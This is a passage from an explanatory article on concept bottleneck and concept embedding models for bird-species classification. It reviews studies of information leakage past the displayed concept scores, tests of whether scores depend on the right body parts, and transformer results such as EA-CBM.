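Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the species from the true per-image labels of the 112 concepts. The best, a small neural network, reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing. This isn't a strict ceiling, because each label is one person's yes-or-no judgment and a model's graded scores could contain more visual detail. But concept models commonly exceed 70%, which the annotated concepts alone don't explain.

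### Probing the displayed scores

The audit's first test looks for a bypass in two models with ResNet-18 backbones. One is an ordinary concept bottleneck whose concepts and classes were trained jointly. The other is a concept embedding model, a design from 2022 that gives the classifier a whole vector for each concept. The network computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept score p:

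v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

Each vector in the audited model has 16 numbers, so with 112 concepts the classifier receives 1,792 numbers while the user sees 112 scores. Suppose "black wing" has a score of 1 for both a crow and a raven, but v⁺ is (1, 5) for the crow and (1, −5) for the raven. The classifier can tell the birds apart by the second number, even though their displayed scores are the same.

Saralajew and colleagues froze each model and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on its displayed scores. The bypass gap is the model's accuracy minus the probe's.

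| Model and labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Bypass gap | Probe on scores rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 | 69.5% |
| Concept embedding, per-image labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 | 38.8% |
| Ordinary bottleneck, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 | 68.5% |
| Ordinary bottleneck, per-image labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 | 52.1% |

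A probe on the concept embedding model's vectors reached 75.0% with species labels and 68.6% with per-image labels, close to the model's own accuracy. The vectors therefore contain the information missing from the displayed scores, and a weak probe doesn't explain the low result for the scores. The ordinary bottleneck's small gap is harder to interpret because its classifier was trained together with the backbone, while the probe was trained afterward. Saralajew and colleagues think this may explain part of the gap, so differences of a few points are weak evidence of a bypass.

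Class information can also leak through the scores themselves. With per-image labels, rounding the concept embedding model's scores to yes or no lowered the probe's accuracy by another 13 points, so small differences, such as 0.7 versus 0.9, had helped to identify the species. With species labels, rounding changed almost nothing, because the yes-or-no pattern itself indicates the species. Matching each photograph's rounded scores to the most similar species pattern gave the right species 70.5% of the time. Rounding therefore doesn't prevent leakage when all photographs of a species have the same labels.

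Other researchers define leakage through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If Cᵢ is a concept's true label, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it and Y the class, the representation leaks class information when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

A representation can also leak information about other concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed a score for each kind of leakage and found both kinds in concept embedding models. Leakage is hard to estimate for continuous vectors, and its true amount is unknown for real photographs. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) therefore checks its estimates on artificial data in which the researchers control the amount of leakage.

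### What interventions can show

If accuracy rises as a person corrects more concept scores, the classifier evidently uses those scores, but it may also use information about the image that bypasses them. In a concept embedding model, for example, correcting "black wing" to "present" passes v⁺ to the classifier, including anything else v⁺ contains about the image.

Interventions also don't test whether a score depends on the right part of the image. If it depends on the wrong part, a correct intervention can make the prediction worse. Suppose the "black wing" score responds to the head, so it is high for nearly every crow and the classifier gives it a large weight. If a birdwatcher sets the score to zero for a brown juvenile crow, the change is right about the wing but removes the model's best evidence for "crow", which may turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

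The usual CUB experiment can't detect this problem because it takes its "true" values from species-level labels. It would set the juvenile's wing to black, which in effect gives the model a hint about the species. The audit didn't include interventions, but it tested the assumption behind them, that scores respond to the evidence a person would inspect.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is often necessary because most concept lists are incomplete. If a list lacks "scales", for example, the model can't reliably recognize reptiles unless information about scales reaches the classifier in some other way. A model limited to an incomplete list would be easier to explain but too inaccurate to use.

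The main experiment used only 22 CUB concepts. A bottleneck with minimal leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while a hybrid with 500 additional unnamed inputs reached 73.3%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well.

Some leaky models hardly responded to corrections when concepts were missing. To fix this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second classification loss, computed after replacing all the concept scores with their true values. This loss is low only if the classifier uses the corrected concepts well and the unnamed inputs supply the information the concepts lack. When this loss had a large weight, the hybrid and other previously unresponsive models became more accurate as their concepts were corrected.

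Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the extra information covers what the concept list leaves out and the information about each listed concept stays in the part of the representation that a correction replaces. The classifier must still learn to use that part, so training matters as well as design.

The hybrid also seems to use the concepts much as the non-leaky model does. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the additional loss, they shared only 2.0. However, this comparison does not measure how much the other inputs contribute together. Five inputs with a weight of 1 can matter less than 500 inputs with a weight of 0.1. The hybrid's lead of 26 points suggests that its unnamed inputs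 decide many predictions.

The argument is convincing about accuracy and corrections, but the list of concepts is still not a full explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this and points out that a non-leaky model's explanation is also incomplete if it lacks important concepts. Leakage can also make corrections less effective when the images differ from those in training. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage is harmless, but want researchers to identify its source before crediting the concepts for the model's accuracy. Reporting the bypass gap alongside accuracy would be a simple way to do part of this.

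### How species information gets into the scores

In the audit's next experiment, a linear probe predicts the species from frozen concept scores alone, so the prediction cannot use species information that bypasses the scores. Each score is the highest cosine similarity between a learned concept vector and the features at any position in the image. All the models in the next table learned from species-level labels.

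| Backbone | Image area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet-33 lowers species accuracy from 72% to 43%, not far above the 37.5% that the true per-image labels support. Most of ResNet-50's advantage over the labels therefore seems to come from evidence outside a small patch. But concept accuracy falls too, since a small patch can't show a whole wing pattern, and the backbones may differ in more than their receptive fields. The match with 37.5% is also loose, because BagNet-33's scores supported only 25% accuracy when it was trained on per-image labels.

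Training on species labels as well as concepts raised BagNet-33's species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The classification loss added species information to the concept scores but made them less faithful to the concepts they are named for. Concept and species accuracy were both worse, on both backbones tested, when all concepts shared one projection of the features instead of each having its own.

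The length of the feature vector also carries information about the species. An ordinary concept score is a dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between two vectors times their lengths. In a standard bottleneck, the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores, so a photograph with a long feature vector tended to score high on many concepts. Removing the effect of length cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

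### The head as a stand-in for other parts

Since each BagNet-33 feature depends on a known square of 33 × 33 pixels, a concept score can be traced to the patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often this patch was centered within about 34 pixels of the correct body part. They included only concepts that were present and that the model predicted correctly.

| Body part | Trained on species labels | Trained on per-image labels |
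|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained with species-level concept labels, the model often predicted wing, body and tail concepts from the head, which is a good clue to the species. Per-image labels reduced this problem with the same backbone. Limiting a score to a small patch therefore makes its evidence local, but that patch may still be in the wrong place.

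A stricter test compared parts that can share an attribute, such as the belly and throat, which can both be white. It measured how often a concept's best patch was closer to its own part than to the other. The rate was 51.9% with species labels and 56.9% with per-image labels, where chance is 50%.

### Blurring the relevant part

Part occlusion is a more direct test and works with any backbone. For each concept that was present, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part it describes and recorded how far the concept's score fell. They compared this drop with the drop from blurring a random region or an unrelated part.

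| Measure | BagNet-33 model | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when the concept's part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Additional fall compared with a random region | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Additional fall compared with an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Species predictions that changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the first model's scores run from −1 to 1 and the concept embedding model's run from 0 to 1. Blurring the part hardly moved the concept embedding model's score but changed 19.4% of its species predictions. Someone comparing the scores before and after blurring would see almost no reason for the changed predictions.

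Scores near 1 can hide large changes inside a network. If a concept's logit falls from 6 to 4, for example, its probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. But this probably doesn't explain the changed predictions, because the classifier receives vectors mixed according to this probability, and such a small change barely affects the mix. The vectors themselves, or the scores of other concepts, must have changed more.

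In BagNet-33, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 and changed 49.4% of predictions. For other parts, the figures were 0.135 and 13.9%. This again suggests that the model often uses the head as evidence for concepts about the rest of the bird.

Earlier tests had similar results. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compares masking a concept's region with masking an unrelated concept's region. According to Saralajew and colleagues, neither kind of masking changed a concept embedding model's concept accuracy on CUB by more than 3.5 points. They also cite a 2025 study by Jeon and colleagues, in which the scores of label-free bottlenecks kept 87–90% of their value after the concept's region was deleted.

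### What this implies for transformers

The audit used only ResNet and BagNet backbones, so applying its findings to transformers is inference. The bypass in a concept embedding model comes from the vectors its classifier receives, so it would remain possible with a transformer backbone. An ordinary transformer also resembles the audit's ResNet-50 more than its BagNets, since every patch token can depend on the whole image. We therefore expect species information to enter its concept scores easily when it learns from species-level labels. For the same reason, a concept map that marks the right part should be weaker evidence on a transformer than on a BagNet.

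Some researchers have run comparable tests on transformers. Huang and colleagues measured concept localization on three transformer backbones, and Patrício and colleagues ran a deletion test on medical concept predictions. In the most informative experiment, reported in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) used CLIP's ViT-L/14 to test both localization and the effect of removing parts.

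Their model, EA-CBM, computes a value for each concept at each of 256 patch tokens. The average of these values is the concept score, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the scores alone. Training updates the transformer's last layer and uses annotated regions in three extra loss terms:

- Matching: the average features of a region, such as the wing, should fit its own concept better than other concepts.
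- Grounding: the concept's map should be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
- Removal: obscuring the region in the image should lower the score, while obscuring another part of the same object should hardly change it.

Yan and colleagues trained the model with different combinations of these terms. The next table shows the results on CUB, with one run per combination. Map hits use the same 90 × 90 pixel box as the benchmark of Huang and colleagues. The last column shows how often removing the concept's own part lowered the score more than removing a similar area elsewhere on the bird.

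| Extra loss terms | Species accuracy | Map hits | Own part matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Matching and grounding | 86.1% | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Removal | 86.5% | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 85.9% | 98.4% | 96.1% |

Matching and grounding made the maps almost perfect but hardly changed what the scores depended on. The removal term made the scores depend on the right part, although most of the maps still missed it. On this transformer, then, localization is a poor guide to whether a score depends on the marked region. Species accuracy was about the same in all four cases, so measuring it alone would not have revealed these differences.

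Yan and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model on the same backbone. On CUB, removing the right part lowered its score more than removing a control region in 67.7% of cases. On the other five datasets with annotated regions, the figure ranged from 51.3% to 82.8%, compared with 78.2% to 100% for EA-CBM with all three terms.

The localization results do not show the consistent disadvantage for transformers that Huang and colleagues found. Twelve older concept models located the right CUB part 22–56% of the time with CLIP's transformer and 24–54% with CLIP's ResNet-50, and seven of the twelve did better with the transformer. The disadvantage may therefore depend on the pretrained model or on how researchers compute the maps.

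EA-CBM's advantage in the removal test comes partly from its training, which removed the same body parts in a similar way but filled the gaps differently. Training also requires part positions, but with positions for only 200 CUB images, EA-CBM's maps hit the right part 81.7% of the time.

Even with all three terms, its concept predictions on CUB remained poor. Their mean average precision, which measures how well the scores rank photographs with a concept above those without it, was 32.1%, compared with 31.6% for the best older model. A score can therefore depend on the right part and still be wrong. Removing a wing shows that a "yellow wing" score depends on the wing, but testing whether it depends on the color yellow would require changing only the wing's color.
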